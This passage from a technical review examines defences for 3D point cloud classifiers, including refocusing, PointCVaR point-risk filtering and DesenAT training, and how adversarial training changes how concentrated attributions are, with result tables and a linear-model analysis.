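| Drop local | 79.3% | 82.0% | 0.87 |
| Add global | 70.5% | 90.2% | 0.33 |
| Add local | 72.5% | 82.9% | 0.62 |

Accuracy on clean objects fell from 92.6% to 91.6%. The gain with global outliers is expected, since the filter can discard 200 points and at most 50 are outliers. Local clusters contain up to 500 added points, so the filter probably leaves some in place.

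Random deletion adds no foreign points that could be removed, so the improvement there probably comes from training on clouds of different sizes. This corruption, called "Drop global", leaves between 256 and 768 points, which is within the training range of 256 to 1,024. Ren and colleagues forbid training with operations similar to the test corruptions, and it is debatable whether removing influential points counts as one. A DGCNN trained on random subsets of the same sizes would show how much of the gain comes from the choice of points.

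Refocusing did not help with rotation or scaling at all. The removal of stray points explains the pattern of gains more directly than Levi and Gilboa's account, in which refocusing succeeds by bringing the focus of damaged clouds back towards that of clean ones. If that were sufficient, rotated objects should have improved too, unless rotation had hardly changed their focus.

Refocusing also lowered the mCE of RPC, a network that Ren and colleagues assembled from the most robust components in their benchmark, from 0.863 to 0.728. For GDANet, which processes contours and flat areas separately, the mCE fell from 0.892 to 0.718. The improvement was much smaller when training included WOLFMix, which deforms objects and mixes parts of different ones. WOLFMix alone gave DGCNN an mCE of 0.590, and adding refocusing lowered it to 0.560.

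Levi and Gilboa also tried removing points just before pooling, which requires only one run of the network. This gave DGCNN an mCE of 0.818. By that stage, an outlier has already affected its neighbours' features, which also limited mode pooling in DGCNN.

#### Refocusing in pre-trained networks

Li, Ma and Yin (2026), in *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification*, applied the idea to large pretrained networks. For ULIP-2, which learned to match point clouds with images and text, point selection alone lowered the mCE from 0.863 to 0.656. Their full method, PSFT, which adds prompts and a feature filter, lowered it to 0.530.

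PSFT had mixed results on damaged versions of real scans. Compared with retraining all the weights, it lowered the mCE of ULIP-2 by 0.092 and Uni3D-B by 0.099, but raised that of Point-BERT by 0.039 and Point-MAE by 0.119. Li and colleagues also used ModelNet40-C, a benchmark from *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022) that reports error rates directly. With PSFT, Point-BERT's error rate fell from 36.7% to 9.9% when the clouds contained background points, but rose from 54.7% to 56.9% when part of the object was hidden, where removing points cannot restore the missing part.

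PSFT keeps fN points according to its formula, whereas Levi and Gilboa's method keeps (1 − f)N. With f = 0.2, PSFT would keep 205 points instead of 819, and it would keep more points, rather than fewer, from clouds with higher focus. Li and colleagues also argue for keeping more points when focus is higher, so the formula is probably not a misprint. If their experiments followed it, the benefit comes more from removing influential points at all than from Levi and Gilboa's rule for how many to remove.

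### The Shape-Invariant attack and what the attacker knew

Levi and Gilboa also tested refocusing against the Shape-Invariant attack, which slides points along the object's surface. The table gives attack success rates on ModelNet40, so lower is better. LPF-Defense trains the network to rely on smooth, low-frequency features of the shape.

| Defence | DGCNN | PointNet | GDANet |
|---|---|---|---|
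| None | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Statistical outlier removal | 75.6% | 78.4% | 69.9% |
| Random removal of 30% of points | 68.6% | 97.6% | 72.4% |
| LPF-Defense | 47.8% | 98.2% | 52.6% |
| 600 least influential points | 43.5% | 74.1% | 32.9% |
| Refocusing | 37.5% | 72.0% | 34.6% |

Refocusing did well on DGCNN and GDANet, but on PointNet it was only 6.4 percentage points better than ordinary outlier removal. It still made the attack on PointNet more visible, raising the average Chamfer distance from 0.0002 to 0.0011. Keeping a fixed 600 points worked nearly as well as the adaptive rule on DGCNN and PointNet, and slightly better on GDANet. Most of the protection therefore comes from discarding influential points rather than from using focus to decide how many to discard.

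Levi and Gilboa deliberately gave the attacker one advantage by calculating the attack's sensitivity ranking of points on the same type of network that they attacked, so the ranking did not have to transfer between architectures. The attack also seems to have received feedback from the defended classifier, since it needed an average of 107 queries for undefended DGCNN and 1,376 with refocusing. This difference would be hard to explain if the attack had never tested its changes against the defence.

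But they report no attack designed to defeat the filter. Trial and error with small steps is a weaker test than a search that uses gradients through the whole procedure. The filter's choice of points has no useful gradient, but an attacker could work around this, as Sun and colleagues did with DUP-Net, and favour changes to points that the filter keeps.

An attacker could also exploit the rule in step 3 by adding points that win many features, which could raise f and make the filter discard more of the object. Levi and Gilboa suggest attacks that produce a chosen focus value as future work. The 37.5% result shows that refocusing hinders this particular attack, but the robustness of refocusing to an adaptive attacker remains unknown until someone tests such attacks.

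### Influence on outliers

Focus shows how unevenly a network divides influence among points, but not whether the influential points belong to the object. In their 2024 paper on fast explanations, Levi and Gilboa measured this directly. They used the sum-of-features score described earlier:

R = (sum of the outliers' scores) / (sum of all points' scores)

Levi and Gilboa averaged R over the clouds with added global outliers. Since these clouds contain 10 to 50 outliers among more than a thousand points, R would average about 3% if all points had equal scores. The outliers had larger features than ordinary points in all three networks. This surprised them because earlier work on images had found smaller features for unfamiliar inputs.

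The networks that gave outliers a larger share of the influence were less accurate. GDANet had the highest accuracy with outliers (74.3%), followed by RPC (72.6%) and DGCNN (70.5%). The order was the same when Levi and Gilboa tested the networks on chairs from ScanObjectNN (43.6%, 41.0% and 38.5%).

Levi and Gilboa call the relationship linear, but three networks are too few to establish that, and their accuracies with outliers differ by less than four percentage points. The differences on real chairs are even less certain. The percentages for chairs correspond to 17, 16 and 15 correct answers out of 39, or the same fractions of a multiple such as 78, so the ranking may depend on a few objects. PointNet would have been a useful addition because its accuracy with outliers is only 12.1%, so it should have a much higher R.

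The idea behind R is still more specific than the spread hypothesis. It predicts errors when influence falls on points that do not belong to the object, however evenly the network divides the rest. In practice, using R requires knowing which points are outliers, which is easy in a benchmark that added them but not in a new scan.

### Point risk

A filter has to guess which points are foreign. Refocusing uses pooled features for this, whereas Li, Lu and colleagues, in *PointCVaR* (AAAI 2024), use gradients. They define a point's risk as the length of the gradient of a score S with respect to that point's features:

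rᵢ = ‖∂S / ∂xᵢ‖

They calculate this for the coordinates and several internal layers, divide each result by the size of that layer's whole gradient, and take the average. S combines the classification loss on the network's own prediction with a measure of how unevenly the points are spaced, so the method needs neither the correct label nor retraining.

In most clouds, a few points have a high risk and the rest have very little. Li and colleagues measure the highest risks with conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a quantity from finance. At the 99% level, it is the average risk of the riskiest 1% of points. Clouds with added noise had significantly higher CVaR than their clean versions in every comparison (p < 0.01). This agrees with Levi and Gilboa's finding that outliers concentrate influence, although the two studies use different attribution methods and measures of concentration.

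PointCVaR chooses which points to remove so that the CVaR of the remaining points is as low as possible. Li and colleagues write this as a linear program, but in practice they sort the points by risk and delete the riskiest. The single-step version removes about 8% of the cloud at once. The multi-step version removes about 5% in total over 20 rounds, two to three points at a time, and recalculates the risks after each round.

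The table gives PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 with different kinds of added points. In the backdoor attack, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever a small ball appears at a particular place.

| Added points | No filter | Statistical outlier removal | Single-step | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points | 5.4% | 72.3% | 82.4% | 88.0% |
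| Random clusters | 52.6% | 65.7% | 63.9% | 70.0% |
| Adversarial points, Chamfer penalty | 2.4% | 84.9% | 88.7% | 85.3% |
| Adversarial clusters | 0.3% | 63.9% | 63.9% | 67.8% |
| Adversarial objects | 0.4% | 36.9% | 48.9% | 62.8% |
| Backdoor ball | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 85.7% |

Only the multi-step version removed the backdoor ball effectively, and it needed many rounds. With five rounds instead of 20, accuracy was 35.8%. Max-pooling is a likely reason. Within a compact ball, a few points supply the pooled features, and their neighbours have zero gradients until those points are removed. However, the method also deletes points from undamaged objects. Accuracy on clean clouds was 85% with the multi-step version and 88.5% with the single-step version.

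Li and colleagues also placed the single-step filter in front of an adversarially trained PointNet, which raised its accuracy under Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack from 1.9% to 87.7%. Such a large gain from deleting 8% of the points suggests that the attack was precisely fitted to the unfiltered network. DUP-Net also looked strong until an attack targeted the complete defence. The main experiments on PointCVaR include no attack aimed at the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could penalise high point risk and spread the change over many points so that none stands out.

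## What robust training does to attributions

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked inputs, concentrates attribution on images and tabular data. The pooling experiment might suggest the reverse, since the versions of PointNet with more evenly spread attribution resisted the One Point Attack better than the original.

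### Adversarial training on images and tables

Chalasani and colleagues trained three versions of each classifier: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training against an attacker who could change every input number by up to ε, and one with ordinary training plus an L1 penalty. The penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, which pushes many weights towards zero. The L1 version shows how concentrated a standard method can make the attributions without any attacks.

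The image models were convolutional networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The models for the two tabular datasets, Mushroom and Spambase, were logistic regressions, which have a single layer of weights. Each model's score is the Gini coefficient of the absolute Integrated Gradients (IG) attributions for each test input, averaged over the test inputs. The table gives the change in this score relative to ordinary training.

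| Dataset | ε | Gini, adversarial | Accuracy lost | Gini, L1 penalty | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | +0.06 | 0.8% | +0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | +0.06 | 4.7% | +0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | +0.081 | 0.57% | +0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.1 | +0.06 | 2.5% | +0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.1 | +0.17 | 0.9% | +0.15 | 0.1% |

Adversarial training raised the Gini coefficient on all five datasets. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, gave almost the same increases as IG on MNIST (0.06) and Fashion-MNIST (0.08). The ε of 1.0 for CIFAR-10 is presumably one brightness level out of 255, since on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 1.0 would let the attacker turn any image into any other.

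An increase of 0.06 can be substantial if the Gini coefficient is already high, as it tends to be on MNIST, where most pixels are black. If the attribution were split equally among some of the pixels and the rest had none, a rise from 0.90 to 0.96 would mean that the share of pixels with any attribution fell from 10% to 4%.

Accuracy in the comparison was measured on unaltered inputs. The extra concentration came with little loss of that accuracy, but the results do not establish whether the models with the largest increases in concentration were also the most robust.

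### A smaller effect in CLIP

A more recent paper, *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (Bok, Waseda and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller difference between CLIP, a large network that matches images with text, and two adversarially trained variants called TeCoA and FARE. The researchers trained a linear model to predict each network's internal description of a photograph from recordings of brain activity in people looking at it. They then covered patches of the photograph and measured how much the match between the predicted and actual descriptions fell.

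The table gives the averages for four people. The budget is the largest change to a pixel during adversarial training, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Budget | Gini | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | None | 0.232 to 0.235 | 0.991 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 0.232 to 0.241 | 0.989 to 0.990 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 0.242 to 0.255 | 0.988 to 0.989 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 0.246 to 0.262 | 0.988 to 0.989 |
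| FARE | 4/255 | 0.259 to 0.277 | 0.986 to 0.988 |

The direction agrees with Chalasani and colleagues' result, and a larger budget gave slightly more concentration. But the largest increase in Gini for any one person was 0.043, while the Gini of individual images under standard CLIP ranged from 0.063 to 0.460. Bok and colleagues conclude that overall spread does not distinguish the networks. The difference was clearer when they reduced the maps to a coarser resolution, where entropy fell for the robust variants but stayed fairly stable for CLIP.

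Robust training changed where the attribution fell more than how concentrated it was. Bok and colleagues compared the top 1% of pixels in CLIP's maps with the top 1% in each robust variant's maps. In each comparison, less than 10% of the pixels selected in either map were selected in both.

These maps explain a match with brain activity rather than a classification, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers. The method also blurs the maps by adding up the effects of covering squares up to 65 pixels wide, which may hide differences in how concentrated the attributions are.

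### Why weak inputs lose their weight

Chalasani and colleagues can explain the effect mathematically for models with one layer. Such a model calculates a score w·x, the sum of its inputs multiplied by their weights, and predicts one of two categories according to the sign. If the correct category is y = 1 or y = −1, the loss has the form g(−y w·x), where g is a convex function that never decreases. The most damaging attack moves each input by ε in the direction that hurts, which gives the loss

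g( ε Σ|wᵢ| − y w·x )

Adversarial training thus also penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which helps to explain why the L1 penalty did almost as well on the two tables. Unlike the L1 penalty, the adversarial penalty is inside g, so it matters most for inputs that the model misclassifies or only narrowly gets right.

The main theorem describes how one training step changes the weights on average. Let aᵢ be the average of y xᵢ, after shifting each input so that its averages for the two categories are equally far from zero. This measures how strongly the input is associated with the category. If a weight has the correct sign and its input is independent of the others within each category, the average change in the weight's size is at most

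ḡ (aᵢ − ε)

where ḡ is the average slope of g under attack. With ḡ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, an input of strength 0.30 has a limit of +0.10, so its weight can grow. An input of strength 0.04 has a limit of −0.03, so its weight shrinks. Without an attacker, and with the same slope, the limits would be +0.15 and +0.02, and both weights could grow. Adversarial training therefore removes inputs whose connection to the category is weaker than the attacker's budget.

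A second result connects the weights to the attributions. For a one-layer model with output F and baseline x′,

IGᵢ = [F(x) − F(x′)] · wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′) / Σ wⱼ(xⱼ − xⱼ′)

An input with zero weight has zero attribution, so sparse weights lead to sparse attributions.

Chalasani and colleagues also prove that, for these models, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on unstable attributions. The penalty is the largest sum of absolute IG values that any permitted change to the input can produce, with the original input as the baseline and the loss as F. This result concerns how much attributions vary near an input, which is separate from how concentrated they are.

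The explanation is incomplete even for one-layer models, because the theorem covers a single average step, not the weights at the end of training. It also does not extend to the convolutional networks, where the L1 penalty produced much less concentration than adversarial training did. This suggests that sparse weights are not the main cause. Chalasani and colleagues draw the same conclusion but do not identify the main cause.

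### How many inputs the attacker can change

The attacker in these experiments could change every input slightly, while the One Point Attack moves one point as far as it likes. A linear score shows why this difference matters. If every input may move by at most e, the score w·x can change by at most

e × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

If only one input may move by e, the largest possible change is e times the largest absolute weight. The table compares two sets of four weights.

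| | w = (1, 0, 0, 0) | w = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of w | 1 | 1 |
| Gini | 0.75 | 0 |
| Worst change, one input moves | 1.0e | **0.5e** |
| Worst change, two inputs move | 1.0e | 1.0e |
| Worst change, three inputs move | **1.0e** | 1.5e |
| Worst change, all four move | **1.0e** | 2.0e |

The spread weights are safer if the attacker can move one input, and the concentrated weights are safer if the attacker can move three or four. If the attacker is instead limited to a total L2 distance of e, the worst change is e times the length of w, which is the same for both sets of weights. The association Tan and Kotthaus reported between spread and robustness can therefore hold for one kind of attack and Chalasani and colleagues' finding for another.

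The comparison depends on both sets of weights having the same length. Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the original score, because the change must be large enough to reverse the prediction. Suppose the model predicts one category for positive scores and another for negative ones. The table gives the value of e at which the score reaches zero.

| Input x | Inputs that move | Concentrated weights | Spread weights |
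|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | One | 1 | **4** |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | All four | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | One | 1 | **1.6** |
| (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | All four | **1** | 0.4 |

When all four inputs are equally informative, spreading the weights has no disadvantage, because the score and the worst change both double. Concentrating the weights helps only in the last row, where three of the inputs contribute little to the score but let the attacker change it just as much. Under the theorem, adversarial training removes these inputs.

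### Limits of the linear argument

In a deep network, the gradient near a given input takes the place of the fixed weights w, so the argument holds approximately for very small movements. It may fail for larger ones, because the gradient changes along the way. The One Point Attack relies on large movements, and the pooling operator's response to extreme values explained its results better than concentration did.

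Attributions also differ from gradients. With a baseline at the origin, IG can give a point near the centre a small attribution even if moving it slightly would change the score a lot. The Gini coefficient also does not measure overall size, so doubling all the weights doubles the worst-case change in the score but leaves the coefficient the same.

The theorem also fits point clouds poorly because it compares the strengths of fixed inputs, such as a particular column in a table, and the points of a cloud have no fixed order. Adversarial training therefore cannot discard weak points in advance as it can a weak column. It could only teach the network to ignore certain positions or shapes, which the theorem does not cover.

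The results for pooling are a reason not to apply the argument directly. Sum-pooling had a lower Gini coefficient than max-pooling, so the argument suggests it should be weaker when all points can move. Sun and colleagues found the opposite in adversarially trained networks, although they did not measure attributions.

### Training without the most influential points

For point clouds, the closest evidence suggests that attributions become more even after robust training. In *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the Shapley values of points in two versions of PointNet++, one with ordinary training and one with what they call adversarial training. The training clouds for the second version were made with alterations similar to the test corruptions, not with gradient attacks.

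Tian and colleagues sorted the Shapley values within each ModelNet40 test object and averaged the values at each rank over all objects. Sorting first removes the need to match points between unordered clouds. The ordinary network had a group of points with very high values, which the robustly trained network lacked on both clean objects and objects with severe rotation, noise or changes in density. The paper plots this difference but does not report a Gini coefficient or entropy, so its size is hard to compare with the changes on images.

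They then designed a training method, DesenAT, to reduce reliance on influential points:

1. Train an ordinary network and calculate the Shapley value of every point in the training objects.
2. Remove a random share of each cloud, starting with the highest values. The published setting for this share is 0.5 to 1, which probably means the share kept, since removing all the points would leave nothing to classify.
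3. Distort the remaining cloud with a random matrix, which can stretch, shear or rotate it, and add noise.
4. Train the network on the clean and altered clouds together, with an extra loss that brings its predictions on the altered cloud closer to those on the clean one.

Despite its name, this procedure does not search for the most damaging change either. The table shows how much each part contributes for PointNet++, averaged over the 15 corruptions in ModelNet40-C.

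| Training | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.6% |
| Random points removed | 76.8% |
| Highest Shapley values removed | 80.5% |
| Distortion and noise only | 80.3% |
| Highest values removed, distortion and noise | 83.1% |
| Complete method, with matched predictions | 85.1% |

Removing the most influential points raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, while removing random points raised it by only 0.3. This kind of control, which the refocusing experiments lacked, suggests that the choice of points matters as well as their number. As with refocusing, removing influential points hardly changed accuracy under rotation (80.1% before and 80.2% after). The largest gain was on clouds with locally increased density, where removing influential points raised accuracy from 71.6% to 85.4% and random removal lowered it slightly to 70.7%.

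The complete method also reduced mean corruption error on newer networks. On a scale where ordinary PointNet++ has an error of 1, the error fell from 0.919 to 0.671 for PointNetMeta-S, from 0.779 to 0.604 for one transformer, and from 0.756 to 0.635 for another. Accuracy on clean objects rose slightly for all four networks.

Tian and colleagues credit these gains to reduced reliance on a few points. The plotted distributions come from the earlier network trained on corruption-like data, not from one trained with DesenAT, so they do not establish this. Training without the most influential points may spread attribution more evenly or concentrate it on other points. All the robustness tests used corruptions, so the gains may not extend to an attacker who optimises the changes.

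### Training against rotations

Shen and colleagues, whose 32-region Shapley values came up earlier, did use an optimised attack during training, searching for the most damaging rotation or shift of each whole cloud. They trained GCNN, a version of DGCNN with fixed neighbours, with and without these attacks. On ModelNet10, a ten-category version of ModelNet40, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean objects from 95.1% to 91.0%.

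A region's sensitivity to rotation is the difference between its highest and lowest attribution over many rotations, divided by the average total of all the absolute attributions. If a region's attribution varies between 1 and 4 and the average total is 20, its sensitivity is 0.15. Sensitivity to other changes, such as making regions more edge-like or flatter, was measured in the same way.

| Measure on ModelNet10 | Ordinary GCNN | Adversarially trained GCNN |
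|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to rotation | 0.174 | 0.034 |
| Sensitivity to shifts | 0.050 | 0.007 |
| Sensitivity to edge-like structure | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Sensitivity to flat structure | 0.022 | 0.027 |
| Correlation of attribution with rotation sensitivity | 0.832 | 0.488 |
| Difference between neighbouring regions under rotation | 0.083 | 0.029 |

The ordinary network's largest attributions fell on the regions most sensitive to rotation, usually at edges and corners. Adversarial training weakened this link and made attributions much more stable under rotation. Sensitivity to local structure rose slightly, which Shen and colleagues interpret as a shift in the network's reliance from the object's orientation to its shape.

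The last row of the table measures smoothness, which is how similar the attributions of neighbouring regions are. Smoothness fell by almost two thirds, but this does not show that attribution became less concentrated, because smoothness can change while concentration stays the same. For example, if six regions in a row have attributions of 1, 3, 1, 3, 1 and 3, neighbours differ by 2 on average. If the same values are rearranged as 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3, neighbours differ by only 0.4 on average, but the Gini coefficient is 0.25 in both cases.

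The ordinary network's value shows the same problem. Shen and colleagues divide the differences by the gap between the complete and empty clouds' scores. If one of the 32 regions had all the attribution, the result would be about 0.06, below the 0.083 they measured. The higher value probably reflects large positive and negative attributions that partly cancel, so a map may measure as smoother simply because it has less cancellation.

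This division also explains why the difference under rotation on ShapeNet objects appeared to rise slightly after adversarial training, from 0.050 to 0.054. The adversarially trained network classified an empty cloud as a knife, which made the measure very large for real knives. Without the knives, the measure fell from 0.049 to 0.022.

Shen and colleagues also measured interactions between regions. The interaction of two regions is the extra effect of having both present, beyond their separate effects. In the chair example used for Shapley values, the legs and back alone have an interaction of 8 − 4 − 2 + 0 = 2. When the seat is also present, the interaction is 8 − 6 − 3 + 0 = −1. After adversarial training, interactions were stronger when nearly all the other regions were present. This suggests the network used more of the object's overall structure, but a few regions could still hold most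 of the attribution.

Rotations and shifts of the whole object also fall outside the linear comparison between moving one input and moving them all independently. If every input of a linear score moves by the same amount e, the score changes by

e × |w₁ + … + wₙ|

so positive and negative weights can cancel. The weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) are as evenly spread as possible, yet a common shift has no effect on their score. Concentrated weights such as (0.7, −0.7, 0, 0) are equally safe. Robustness to whole-object movements therefore gives no reason to expect either more or less concentration.

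### The missing measurement on point clouds

None of these studies measures Gini, entropy or focus in a point cloud classifier before and after adversarial training against shifted points. Tian and colleagues come closest, but they trained with corruptions and compared visually. Shen and colleagues used optimised attacks but measured smoothness instead of concentration.

The linear argument implies that a PointNet trained against large movements of a single point should spread its attribution more than an ordinary one, while a PointNet trained against small movements of every point should concentrate it. Researchers could test this by comparing three networks with the same pooling, using IG calculated from the same baseline on objects that all three classify correctly. They should also record the size of the gradients, because a network can become more robust by responding less to every point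 without changing its Gini coefficient.
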